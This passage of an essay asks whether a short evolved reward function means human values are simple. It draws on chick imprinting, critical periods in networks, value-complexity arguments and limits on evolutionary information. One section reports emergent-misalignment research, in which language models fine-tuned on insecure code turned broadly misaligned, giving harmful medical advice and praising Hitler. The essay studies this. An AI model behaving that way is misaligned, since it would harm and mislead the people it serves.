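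The researchers then tested which features of the stuffed fowl attracted the chicks. The chicks preferred an intact fowl to a box covered in small pieces of its skin, but had no such preference when the alternative kept a recognisable head and neck. They also liked a stuffed duck about as much as a hen, and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. So the innate preference is for something as simple as a head on a neck. It is also fairly weak. Versace, Fracasso and colleagues (2017) report in *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* that, in earlier studies, chicks directed only 59 to 73 per cent of their approach towards a hen when the alternative was a scrambled hen.

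A weak and crude preference can still be useful because, in nature, the nearest large moving thing with a head is usually the mother. The preference doesn't prevent chicks from learning about other objects, since chicks that had developed it could still imprint on the red box. The preference also needs a trigger. It didn't appear in chicks that sat quietly in a dark incubator, but some handling and a spell in a running wheel were enough to produce it.

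Versace and colleagues found that genes can affect how this preference changes over time. They tested 91 chicks from three breeds, which had been genetically separate for at least eighteen years and were raised the same way on the same farm. In the first five minutes, the chicks preferred the stuffed hen overall, with no clear difference between breeds. After ten to fifteen minutes, two breeds had begun to spend more time near the scrambled hen, while the third still preferred the stuffed one. The researchers suggest that the breeds differ in how much they seek novelty, or in how they react when the hen doesn't respond. Either difference would change what a chick sees in its first hours, and so what it can learn.

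### A short window and a lasting attachment

In a 1950s experiment that Jaynes described in *Imprinting*, a chick could follow a green cardboard cube as the cube moved around a ten-foot alley. Each session lasted 30 minutes. Jaynes counted a chick as imprinted if it spent at least 60 seconds of the last five minutes within a foot of the cube.

Of the chicks that first saw the cube between one and six hours after hatching, 83 per cent imprinted. The share fell with age, and none of the chicks that first saw it at 54 hours or later imprinted. Jaynes tested most of the chicks again ten days after their first session. Only a third of the youngest group still followed the cube, but every chick that had imprinted after its first 12 hours did. Chicks were therefore most likely to imprint in their first six hours, but imprinting was more likely to last if it happened after 12 hours.

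Seventeen chicks saw the cube for half an hour on their second or third day and ignored it. Ten days later, 9 of them followed it. None of the 14 chicks that first saw it at 12 or 13 days old followed it. The early experience had apparently changed what the older birds wanted, even though it had no visible effect at the time. The groups are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

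With longer exposure, a chick can learn to recognise one individual. McCabe reports that after four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model of an adult fowl, chicks could tell it from another with similar plumage. The learning depends on a small part of the forebrain called the IMM, and chicks don't imprint if researchers remove it beforehand. Researchers have also created a preference by sending electrical pulses into the IMM at one of two rates for five hours. The chicks then approached a light that flashed at the same rate.

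Ducklings can also imprint on an abstract relation. After seeing a pair of objects with the same shape, they preferred other matching pairs, even when the objects were new. Ducklings that had seen two different shapes preferred pairs that differed. The ducklings had an innate tendency to attach to something they saw early, and their brains evidently represented the relation as part of what they saw, so this doesn't show that genes can point to the concept of sameness.

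The end of the window is flexible. Jaynes found that a few chicks aged five or six days followed the cube when they spent several hours with it instead of 30 minutes. Many researchers now prefer the term "sensitive period", which doesn't imply sharp boundaries. Experience also helps to end the period. As a chick becomes familiar with its surroundings, it learns to recognize new things and starts to avoid them (*Imprinting and Attachment*).

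Thyroid hormone helps open the window for imprinting. The level of one form, T3, starts to rise in the chick's brain on about the fifteenth day in the egg and peaks just before hatching. More T3 enters the brain during imprinting, and blocking this inflow prevents imprinting, according to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*. An injection of T3 can reopen the window in four-day-old chicks (*Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*), though McCabe notes that extra hormone can't extend it beyond about ten days.

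GABA also affects imprinting, but differently from how it affects the visual cortex of mice. Drugs that activate the GABA-A receptor suppress imprinting on the first day after hatching, and drugs that block it on the fourth day extend the imprinting window. In mice, by contrast, benzodiazepines, which strengthen the same receptor's effect, help open the visual critical period. Evolution seems to have produced more than one way to time learning, so details from one brain region may not apply to another.

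Even the timing of sleep matters. In another experiment that McCabe describes, two groups of chicks had the same training, followed by six hours of rest and six hours in which the researchers kept disturbing them. The groups differed only in which came first. The chicks that rested first later directed about 85 per cent of their approach towards the training object. Those that were disturbed first directed about 56 per cent towards it, close to the 50 per cent that indicates no preference.

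Imprinted preferences can change, although Konrad Lorenz thought imprinting was irreversible. Chicks that had imprinted on a box or cylinder became less attached to it when they were then raised with other chicks. Mallard ducklings raised in nest-like conditions were at first more attracted to the sight of other ducklings than to the sight of the hen. Ducklings probably imprint visually on their mother only after they leave the nest and start following her (*Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings*).

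### A cue that teaches without rewarding

The pull towards hens is close to a drive because it makes a chick approach something. An innate cue can also direct learning without making the learner want anything. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, showed how much a learner can get from one such cue. They wanted to explain how infants learn to recognise hands and to tell where other people are looking, which infants start to do at about three to six months. Both are hard to learn from ordinary video because hands take many shapes and the signs of gaze direction can be subtle.

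The program started with a simple cue called a mover event, in which something moves into a still part of the picture and makes it move or change. It received about 65 minutes of unlabeled video of people moving around and handling objects.

1. The program divides each frame into small squares. It looks for a square that motion enters, stays in briefly and then leaves, with the square looking different afterwards. This doesn't require it to recognise any object.
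2. About 65 per cent of the image patches selected this way show hands, because people usually move things with their hands. The program uses these patches to train a hand detector. At first the detector finds only 2 per cent of all hands, but 97 per cent of what it finds really are hands.
3. The program follows each detected hand for up to two seconds and so collects pictures of the hand in other positions. It also learns where hands tend to be in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. A familiar posture helps it recognise a new hand shape, and a familiar hand shape helps it learn a new posture. After three rounds, it does almost as well as a detector trained on examples that people have labelled.
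4. People often look at an object just as they reach for it. Whenever a mover event occurs, the program records the person's face and the direction from the face to the event. From these examples, it learns to estimate where new people are looking, nearly as accurately as adults who judge the same pictures.

The researchers also tried three general methods for finding interesting parts of an image. Fewer than 2 per cent of the patches these methods selected showed hands. So the mover cue adds something that general learning from the same video might not easily discover, although it could probably be written in a few dozen lines of code. The cue contains no picture of a hand, and the program gets no reward for finding one.

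However, Ullman and colleagues also gave the program a ready-made face detector and a method for linking body parts, so it had more than one innate cue. They acknowledge that infants might learn to notice mover events rather than do so innately. On a rival account of gaze following, a simple learning mechanism may be enough if the child's surroundings provide suitable examples. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports that infants' accuracy differs between horizontal and vertical directions, as a robot model had predicted.

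*Why are you looking at me?* describes how infants look mostly at faces at first and increasingly at hands over their first two years. A learner in the same family that looked at the furniture instead would have quite different training data, even with the same rewards.

### Critical periods in artificial networks

Some learners have critical periods even though nobody built in a mechanism to open or close them. Alessandro Achille and colleagues reported an early example in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the classifiers never fully recovered, much as a child whose cataract is removed too late can be left with poor vision.

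*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) presents similar effects in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. These networks have nothing like inhibitory cells or perineuronal nets. Whether a critical period appears depends mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data. So some of the special influence of early experience may come from learning in many layers, in which case genes wouldn't have to specify it.

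Researchers have also found that a network's ability to combine information from different sources depends heavily on whether it gets matching inputs from those sources early in training. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) cites this work and proposes a systematic way to identify when the critical period occurs. The main aim is to make training more efficient, since engineers could then limit some training methods to the stage when they help.

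These experiments measured how well networks performed, and none of the networks formed an attachment. But the results suggest that anyone who tried to raise an artificial learner like a child would have to check when its sensitive stages occur, because they might differ from a child's even if the rewards were the same.

### What a schedule costs in bits

A simple schedule takes up very little of the genome. Suppose the brain has 100 regions, and each needs a start time, a duration and a learning rate for its most sensitive stage. If each of these numbers takes 8 bits, which allows 256 possible values, the whole schedule takes

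100 × 3 × 8 = 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes.

At 40 bytes per line, that is less than eight lines of code. Listing which regions send signals to which others would take another 10,000 bits, one for each of the 100 × 100 possible connections. Together they would take about 1.6 kilobytes.

Yet a single number in such a schedule can decide what an animal becomes attached to. Imagine two artificial chicks with the same reward function, which gives them more reward the more familiar the nearest object is. Both spend eight hours with a hen on the first day and eight hours with a red box on the second. During each hour with an object, its familiarity changes according to

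increase = learning rate × (1 − familiarity).

The learning rate is 0.1 during the 24-hour sensitive period and 0.005 at all other times. The first chick's period begins at hatching, and the second chick's begins a day later. Eight hours within the period raise familiarity from 0 to 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. Eight hours outside it raise familiarity only to 1 − 0.995⁸, or about 0.04.

| | Familiarity of the hen | Familiarity of the box |
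|---|---|---|
| Sensitive period on day 1 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Sensitive period on day 2 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

On the third day, both chicks enter a pen with the hen and the box. The first gets about fourteen times as much reward near the hen as near the box, and the reverse is true for the second. Each will tend to stay near its favourite, which then becomes even more familiar. The chicks had the same experiences and reward function, and their schedules differed in one 8-bit number.

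Researchers could try something similar with real chicks. They could show every chick one object on the first day and another on the fourth. In half of the chicks, they would block the inflow of T3 on the first day and inject T3 on the fourth. If timing works as in the example, the untreated chicks should prefer the first object and the treated chicks the second. The researchers would also have to check that the treatment did not change other motives, such as the desire for warmth.

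The 2,400 bits don't include the much larger amount of DNA needed to build inhibitory cells, nets and hormones. But many regions share this machinery, so evolution can change one region's timing without encoding the machinery again. This supports the view that the innate specification as a whole can be short. A short specification can also have specific effects. For example, evolution can make chicks likely to attach to their mothers by changing when they learn, without encoding a description of a mother.

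The same fact makes human motivation harder to copy. The reward function in the example, "seek what is familiar", doesn't determine whether a chick will follow a hen or a box. A perfect copy of the human reward function would have the same gap wherever timing matters, whether it had a few crude rewards or thousands of rules. We could include the timing in the chicks' reward function by rewriting it as "seek whatever you saw on your first day", but the copier would still need to know when the learning happens.

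Copying the numbers might not be enough either. A sensitive period on the first day works for chicks because they usually spend that day with their mother. On the same schedule, a learner that developed at a different speed or had different early experiences could become attached to something else.

### Whether timing shapes values or only skills

Proponents of a few crude rewards could reply that these channels mostly affect what people can do, and only slightly affect what they care about. The best-studied critical period affects vision, the artificial networks were learning to process data, and Ullman's program learned to recognise hands. The blind people in Pope's argument are good evidence for this reply, since those blind from birth miss the normal visual experience of those early years.

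But in birds, early timing clearly affects social preferences, including some that matter much later. Young adult Japanese quail prefer their first cousins to the birds they grew up with, which suggests that they learn early what their companions look like and later seek mates who look slightly different. Domestic chickens show a similar preference. McCabe reports that this preference disappears if researchers damage the IMM shortly after hatching, which prevents filial imprinting.

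Whether an animal keeps a learned fear can also depend on when in life it has the experiences that might correct it. If young rodents repeatedly meet something they have learned to fear and nothing bad happens, the fear can disappear for good, whereas in adults it often returns. The difference seems to involve perineuronal nets in the amygdala. Breaking them down in adults makes the loss of fear more like that in young animals, according to *Perineuronal nets control visual input via thalamic recruitment of cortical PV interneurons*.

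The evidence for human values is weaker. The years that siblings spend together in childhood seem to affect how they later feel about each other, but that alone doesn't show there is a critical period. People also form close friendships throughout life. The woman who met Nora at school could have met her at thirty and cared about her just as much, so human friendship can't depend on a critical period as short as a chick's.

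For some human attachments, timing probably affects what people attach to more than whether they attach at all. A chick that follows a box has the same need for company as one that follows a hen. But someone who hoped to copy human concern for others into a machine would care a great deal about what the machine became attached to.

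## Whether a simple reward implies simple values

The two artificial chicks had the same one-line reward function, but one came to prefer a hen and the other a red box. Over a human lifetime, differences like this could add up to values that take far longer to describe than the rewards behind them. So even if the human reward function is short, human values may not be simple.

### What a short reward function limits

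Suppose a program contained a woman's reward function, her innate learning machinery and a record of everything she has experienced. Running it would reproduce her adult values. The shortest description of those values therefore can't be longer than the three parts together, plus a little code to combine them:

K(values) ≤ K(reward function) + K(learner) + K(experience) + c

Here K is description length, and c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The record of experience must also include chance events inside her brain, such as the random starting strengths of her synapses, because they affect what she learns.

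Experience can easily be the largest term. Five thousand lines of reward rules take up 200 kilobytes, and the earlier estimate for brain-related functional DNA allows 25 megabytes for the learner. A diary of 2,000 characters a day for twenty years would add about 15 megabytes. A compressed video of her waking hours over the same twenty years, at one megabit per second, would add about 53 terabytes. Cutting the reward rules from 5,000 lines to one would lower the limit by half a per cent with the diary and by practically nothing with the video.

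*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives a reason to think experience matters this much. It draws on both Byrnes and shard theory to propose that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns mostly from language and which become linked to simple rewards. It presents this proposal as speculative. If the proposal is right, much of the content of a person's values comes from what other people have said and written.

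The inequality sets only a maximum on the complexity of values. A learner that cared only about sugar would have simple values however eventful its life. Human values could also be fairly simple for a reason unrelated to the genome. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong post that connects the genomic bottleneck to simple values, pointed out that any effective learning algorithm needs a strong preference for simple solutions. The commenter didn't think human values were particularly simple, only small enough to leave room in the brain for other things.

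A short reward function does limit how much more information someone would need to reproduce the woman's values if they already had the right learner and the right experience. In that case, 200 kilobytes of reward rules would be enough, however complicated her values were.

### What unlimited computation would change

Strictly defined, description length doesn't depend on how long a program runs. The same commenter noted that with infinite computing power, a few bits might be enough to work out human values, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both the reward function and the experience.

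Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, gives a more specific example. A simple computer with about a hundred internal states might re-run evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one similar to humans. Picking out one species from a hundred billion takes only about 37 bits. But nobody could run this program, and it would be monstrous to create and discard so many minds.

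A useful measure must therefore count only programs that finish in a realistic time. Nobody knows a practical way to regenerate a person's life from the laws of physics, so under this restriction the shortest program that reproduces the record of her experience is still long.

### Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex

Yudkowsky claims that an AI system's goals would have to contain a lot of information if someone tried to write them down in full, without letting the system learn anything more from people. He gives the example of the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, which includes friendship, knowledge, beauty, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could encode this list in one page of Python. Patel said that a reward function could be a single line of Python. Both could be right, because Patel was talking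 about rewards and Yudkowsky about values.

One of the thesis's three parts is that values consist of many independent facts. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes filling the universe with tiny programs that receive high rewards. After a correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after another, a person living in a simulation. The developer then has to explain why relationships should be real. Each correction contains information the system couldn't have worked out from the previous ones.

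Yudkowsky also claims that no clever principle will compress these facts. Fewer than one in a trillion trillion strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990, since saving 10 bytes means saving 80 bits. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most strings are random noise and human values aren't. The first thousand digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them. Frankena's list is better evidence, because attempts to reduce everything on it to pleasure or some other single good have been unconvincing.

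The remaining part is that values are fragile, so an AI system with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might create nothing of value. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent like your friend. Proponents of shard theory reject this part, arguing that moderate changes to a person's values would do little harm.

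The genomic bottleneck is compatible with complex human values. A commenter on *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* asked how values could be complex if a small genome has room for only tens or hundreds of things like a crude face detector. The speaker answered that the complexity thesis is about human values, while the genome holds what he called their generators. Simple generators can take in a lot of data from the world and produce complicated values. He thought that developers who found the generators could give an AI system data similar to what a person in a particular culture receives, and get roughly the values of a person from that culture.

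Yudkowsky's thesis leaves this possibility open. He denies only that a simple direct specification exists, and he explicitly exempts methods in which a system learns what people want.

Other commenters doubted that the generators would be so easy to separate from everything else. One noted that people had much the same genes in the Stone Age but different values, so anyone who wants modern values also has to decide which parts of modern life to supply. Another objected to leaving out genes that have nothing to do with the brain. Thyroid disorders affect people's moods, for example, and someone who went through adolescence in two days would probably end up with different values. If so, the learner in the inequality includes much of the body.

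### The proposal that narrow channels make values learnable

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution made human values learnable by squeezing motivation through a small number of narrow channels, something like the signals in Byrnes's steering subsystem. In the post's model, a long list of n numbers describes everything that might matter to a person, and the brain reduces it to k numbers that drive behaviour. If k is small, an observer should need far fewer examples to work out what the person wants. The author also thinks human values seem inconsistent because this compression loses detail. He says he is confident in the direction of the argument but not in its numbers.

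The numbers come from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which studied a learner that watches an expert and tries to do as well without knowing the expert's reward function. Abbeel and Ng assumed the reward in any situation is a weighted sum of k known features, such as which lane a car is in or how close it is to the next car. The learner estimates the total of each feature that the expert's behaviour produces, then looks for behaviour with nearly the same totals. If every total matches, the reward must match too, whatever the weights are.

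Let m be the number of demonstrations the learner sees. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than ε if

m ≥ 2k ÷ ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(2k ÷ δ).

The discount factor γ sets how much each step counts compared with the one before, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With ten features and γ = 0.99, the first part is 20 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.01), or 20 million. Multiplying by the natural logarithm of 400, which is about 6, gives about 120 million.

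| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, about 10 steps ahead | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| γ = 0.99, about 100 steps ahead | 120 million | 21 billion |

The author concludes that we are "doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion demonstrations. But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and fewer might be enough. So the calculation can't show that complex values are unlearnable.

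In practice, Abbeel and Ng's learner needed far fewer demonstrations. In one experiment, it had to collect rewards on a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With the post's values of ε and δ, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but the learner performed almost as well as the expert after a few. In the driving simulator, it imitated five driving styles, including one that tried to hit other cars, after one two-minute demonstration of each.

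The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10 per cent tolerance, but it is 0.1 per cent of the maximum total reward, which is 1 ÷ (1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. With a 10 per cent tolerance, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for a thousand.

Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* later proved a bound in which the number of features appears only inside the logarithm. With the post's original settings and no other sources of error, the bound requires about 110 million demonstrations for ten features and 190 million for a thousand. A hundred times as many features therefore require less than twice as many demonstrations, instead of 177 times as many. Syed and Schapire believe this improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

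Fewer features can still reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Abbeel and Ng's learner needed fewer when they specified in advance which features carried a reward, but they also gave it the full list of features. With human values, finding that list may be most of the difficulty, since nobody can give a learner a ready-made detector for friendship or fairness. The method guarantees results similar to the expert's in the situation the learner observed, but it doesn't necessarily recover the expert's reward function, so it may not predict what the expert would want in an unfamiliar situation.

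It also isn't clear that evolution used only a few channels. By Marblestone's count, Byrnes's model may have hundreds to thousands of signals, which is closer to the column the author hoped to avoid. Even a narrow channel can carry a lot of information over time. At one bit per second, it would deliver about 79 megabytes in twenty years.

### Few dimensions and short descriptions

Values with few dimensions can still take a long description, though the proposal treats them as simple. The number of dimensions is only how many numbers can vary independently once the features are given. Description length also includes what it takes to define each feature. Abbeel and Ng remark that a driver's true reward might be "personal happiness". That would be a single feature with a single weight, but they point out that nobody knows how to define it in terms a learning program could use.

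| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | Wanting sugar | Wanting "personal happiness" |
| A thousand dimensions | Wanting one of each stamp in a numbered series of 1,000 | Caring about 1,000 people, each for different reasons |

When challenged on this distinction, the poster conceded in the comments that the description length of each dimension could be large, though "not arbitrarily high". That limit holds for a human brain, whose capacity is finite, but it leaves room for very complicated values.

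Studies that compare people can also miss what they have in common. If 1,000 people face the same 1,000 yes-or-no choices and agree on every one, their answers form a table of identical rows. This table has rank one, the lowest possible for a table that isn't all zeros, because one row is enough to reconstruct the rest. But if no rule connects the choices, describing that row takes 1,000 bits. Heritability also leaves out traits that everyone shares, because it measures only variation between people.

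### What models of people's preferences have found

If values have about ten dimensions, as the post suggests testing, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and more slowly after that. Researchers who personalise chatbots have tried something similar. They start from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to score a chatbot's answers.

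A single score for everyone can hide disagreements. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model averages the two preferences and rates both answers about equally, which suits neither user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025) instead describe each person's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few basic reward functions. The model then has to learn only a few weights for a new user, so a handful of comparisons might be enough.

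Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separated what a group of users shares from what is particular to each. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which turns each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. A direction is a set of weights for these numbers, and the answer's score is their weighted sum. Their model predicted about 67 per cent of unseen choices correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the original reward model.

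All of the improvement came from one direction that all users shared. Removing the personal part changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Adapting the model to new users didn't help either, and with only five comparisons per user it made predictions slightly worse. Eldagla and colleagues also report that a bug affected LoRe's published accuracies. In their comparison, LoRe did worse than the original reward model because it had memorised its training examples.

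The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. For artificial users with conflicting tastes, a user's own direction predicted 91 per cent of choices, while a single shared direction predicted only 52 per cent. Planting an artificial preference in one of the real datasets raised accuracy from 54 to 83 per cent. The real users may therefore differ in weaker or more complicated ways, and such differences could explain some of the model's errors, since it gets a third of choices wrong.

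A single shared direction is weaker support for simple values than its small size suggests. Its 4,096 numbers take up only 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each, but they mean nothing without the reward model that produces the 4,096 features, and that model's parameters take up 16 gigabytes at the same precision. The model had already learned from a vast amount of text and many human judgements. Choices between chatbot answers also cover only a small part of what people care about.

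### Directions for goodness in language models

Commenters on the post had a similar disagreement about emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may also give harmful medical advice or praise Hitler. One commenter argued that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this change. If so, the model's understanding of morality might occupy a very small space. The commenter also hoped that training a model to be good in many ways would make it good in others.

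Another commenter replied that such a direction shows where something falls on a scale of goodness the model has already learned, not how complicated that scale is. Models probably also have only one or a few directions for "elephant", but a single 16-bit number wouldn't be enough to explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them.

The first commenter accepted that the direction doesn't describe goodness by itself, because what the model has learned about goodness is in the weights the direction acts on. He argued that this information still can't be enormous, since a model with 8 billion parameters fits in 8 gigabytes and also stores a great deal about other things. He guessed that fewer than ten directions would account for most of the variation in how people judge actions. But 8 gigabytes is ten times the size of the human genome, so a description of values could fit within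 this limit and still be far too large for the genome to hold.

An experiment from July 2026 fits the elephant reply well. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes using a method called LoRA to train versions of the language model Qwen2.5 to write insecure code. LoRA limits the rank of the change to each table of weights, which is the number of independent directions the change can have. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank-one change takes 8,000 numbers to specify, while an unrestricted change takes 16 million.

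With the smallest change, at rank 1, the model became broadly misaligned. General misbehaviour fell almost to zero as the researchers raised the rank to 64, and it was absent when they adjusted all the weights. They suggest that a small change can't add a new mechanism just for insecure code, so training instead strengthens a "misalignment persona" that the model already had. They found that the model had a direction for this persona before the later stages of its training.

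So a short change had a broad effect because it built on something complicated the model had already learned. Innate drives that attach to learned concepts through proxies would work in much the same way.

Emergent misalignment does count somewhat against another of Yudkowsky's arguments. He thinks factual reasoning has a simple core, which is why abilities that evolved for finding fruit also let people discover general relativity. He expects no such core in values, so a system trained to act well on some problems may fail on a very different one. In these language models, how well a model behaves on one kind of problem seems more closely connected to how it behaves on others than he expects. But the models learned from human writing, in which people constantly apply the same moral words to very different acts, so the connection could come from a complicated concept they have absorbed.

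The first commenter suggested measuring how much of a model's weights deals with goodness, which would be closer to a description length than a count of directions would be. Researchers could try this by compressing one copy of a model as far as possible while it still predicts people's moral judgements about unfamiliar cases, and compressing a second copy that only has to interpret what happens in those cases. The difference in size would roughly estimate how much extra information the judgements require. If the difference were a few kilobytes, human values would look simple to anyone who already understood the human world, although that understanding might still take gigabytes.

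## Why a short reward function can be hard to find

Even if the human reward function fits on one page, developers still have to find it. Suppose the shortest specification that works is 1,000 bits long, or 125 bytes, which is about three lines of code at 40 bytes each. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) strings of that length, and knowing the length doesn't tell developers how many they would have to try.

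### What makes a search long or short

A random search is easier when a larger share of the candidates work. If one in a thousand of these strings produced a learner that cared about people, a developer would need about a thousand tries on average and wouldn't have to find the exact human string. If only one string worked, a random search would almost certainly never find it. The first target is broad and the second is narrow, even though the strings are the same length in both cases.

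It also matters whether a partly correct candidate does better than a wrong one. A combination lock is hard to open by guessing, but easy if it clicks each time one digit is right. For a single correct string of 1,000 bits, the difference is enormous:

| When the searcher gets feedback | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| Only when all 1,000 bits are right | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Whenever a block of ten bits is right | 102,400 |
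| Whenever a single bit is right | 2,000 |

Drives probably fall between these extremes. A reward for sugar is useful on its own, but a rule that makes isolation unpleasant only makes the animal miserable unless a second rule brings relief when a companion returns.

Finally, each try takes evolution a lifetime. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, which is about 2³⁷. If each had received a random reward function, and only a complete solution had counted, they would have had a fair chance of finding a 37-bit target, which is less than five characters of text. So evolution must have had feedback on partial solutions, many acceptable solutions, or ancestors that already had most of the answer.

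To try out a reward function, a developer has to complete a full training run and then judge what the system has come to want, which may be harder than the training. Byrnes thinks that a thousand different reward functions could give brain-like learners a thousand wildly different sets of goals. But the learners might behave alike for a while, because allies and resources are useful for almost any goal, so an early test could give good and bad reward functions the same score. Natural selection doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how many descendants an animal leaves, not on its motives.

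### How much information selection can gather

Biologists have tried to calculate how fast natural selection can put information into a genome. Yudkowsky gives a simple version in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If a couple has 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average two of them go on to reproduce. That is one child in eight, or log₂(8) = 3 bits of selection. Mammals have fewer surviving young, and many of the deaths are due to luck, so he estimates that they get about 1 bit per generation, shared among all the traits under selection.

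An early calculation came from Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. He measured genetic information by how unlikely it is that the same result would occur by chance. If a useful variant starts in a thousandth of the population and spreads to everyone, the population gains log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. While it spreads, the individuals without it leave fewer descendants, and this loss of fitness is called the substitutional load. The two are proportional:

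information gained per generation = load ÷ ln 2

With Kimura's estimate of 0.199 for the load, this gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that animals might have gained around 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian if evolution had kept to this standard rate.

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in a later paper, Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. He counts only information that shows up in bodies or behaviour. A species that goes from half blue-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. If each couple has N offspring, the long-term gain is at most about

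log₂(N ÷ 2) bits per generation.

For illustration, Worden allots a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain. Over about 100 million generations, this adds up to 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, for the entire design of an animal's brain. That is a twentieth of the 25 megabytes of brain-related DNA estimated earlier. The 1.25 megabytes would hold about 31,000 lines of code. If a tenth of those lines concerned drives, there would be about 3,100, just enough for Byrnes's "thousands of lines."

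Worden also shows why feedback on partial solutions matters. Suppose a new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The chance that an individual has all 40 bits right is about one in a trillion, so the organ will practically never appear in one step. Now suppose it can evolve in ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. About one individual in 16 has the first stage by chance, and their descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population. All ten stages take about 1,300 generations, not counting the wait for the right variants to appear.

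Worden was responding to the physicist David MacKay, who had argued in 1999 that sexual reproduction makes evolution far faster. In MacKay's model, a genome has G bits and fitness is the number of good ones. That number varies between individuals by about √G, so removing the less fit half of the population raises the average by a similar amount. A genome of 10⁸ bits could then gain around 10,000 bits per generation. Worden objects that the parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, and a product is zero if any one factor is zero.

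Each model seems reasonable for some changes to drives. Many small variants could each make an animal slightly more sociable, and their effects might roughly add up. But a new detector and its connection to reward may be useless unless both are present.

A more general limit comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare how a population is likely to evolve with and without selection, and measure the difference in bits. They prove that the gain in one generation is at most

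k × N × C,

where N is now the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies:

C = Σ x·w·log₂(w),

where x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. Suppose half the population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half 0.9. Then C is only about 0.007 bits, but in a sexual population of 10,000 the limit is about 144 bits per generation.

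This limit is much higher because it allows weak selection on many variants at once. Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection gains as little as one bit per unit of cost when it is extremely strong, but up to N bits when it is weak, where N is the population size. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 variable sites, each with two versions, one slightly better than the other. Selection maintained 88 bits in total, although each site held less than a tenth of a bit.

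We can apply all three limits to the past 2 million years, when the human brain grew rapidly. At 25 years per generation, that is 80,000 generations.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Bits in 80,000 generations | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura, standard rate | 0.29 | 23,000 | about 70 |
| Worden, four offspring per couple | 1 | 80,000 | 250 |
| Hledík and colleagues, N = 10,000 and C = 0.03 | 600 | 48 million | 150,000 |

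These totals cover every trait, including the immune system and the shape of the feet. If the brain got a tenth, it would have gained about 7, 25 or 15,000 lines. The last figure is an upper limit that real populations probably don't come close to. At the same rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

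The limits differ too much for us to work out how many new drives humans have. But the stricter two, like the comparison with chimpanzees, suggest that most of the human reward function is older than our species. If so, evolution had to find only a short addition to a reward function that already worked in other primates. A developer starting from nothing has to find the older part too.

### Experiments that evolve rewards

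In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of plants, predators and small creatures that each had two neural networks. One network was inherited and fixed, and rated how good the creature's situation was. The other chose actions and learned, during the creature's life, to choose ones that improved the rating. Creatures that reproduced passed on their networks, with occasional mutations. Ackley and Littman didn't specify what the creatures should want.

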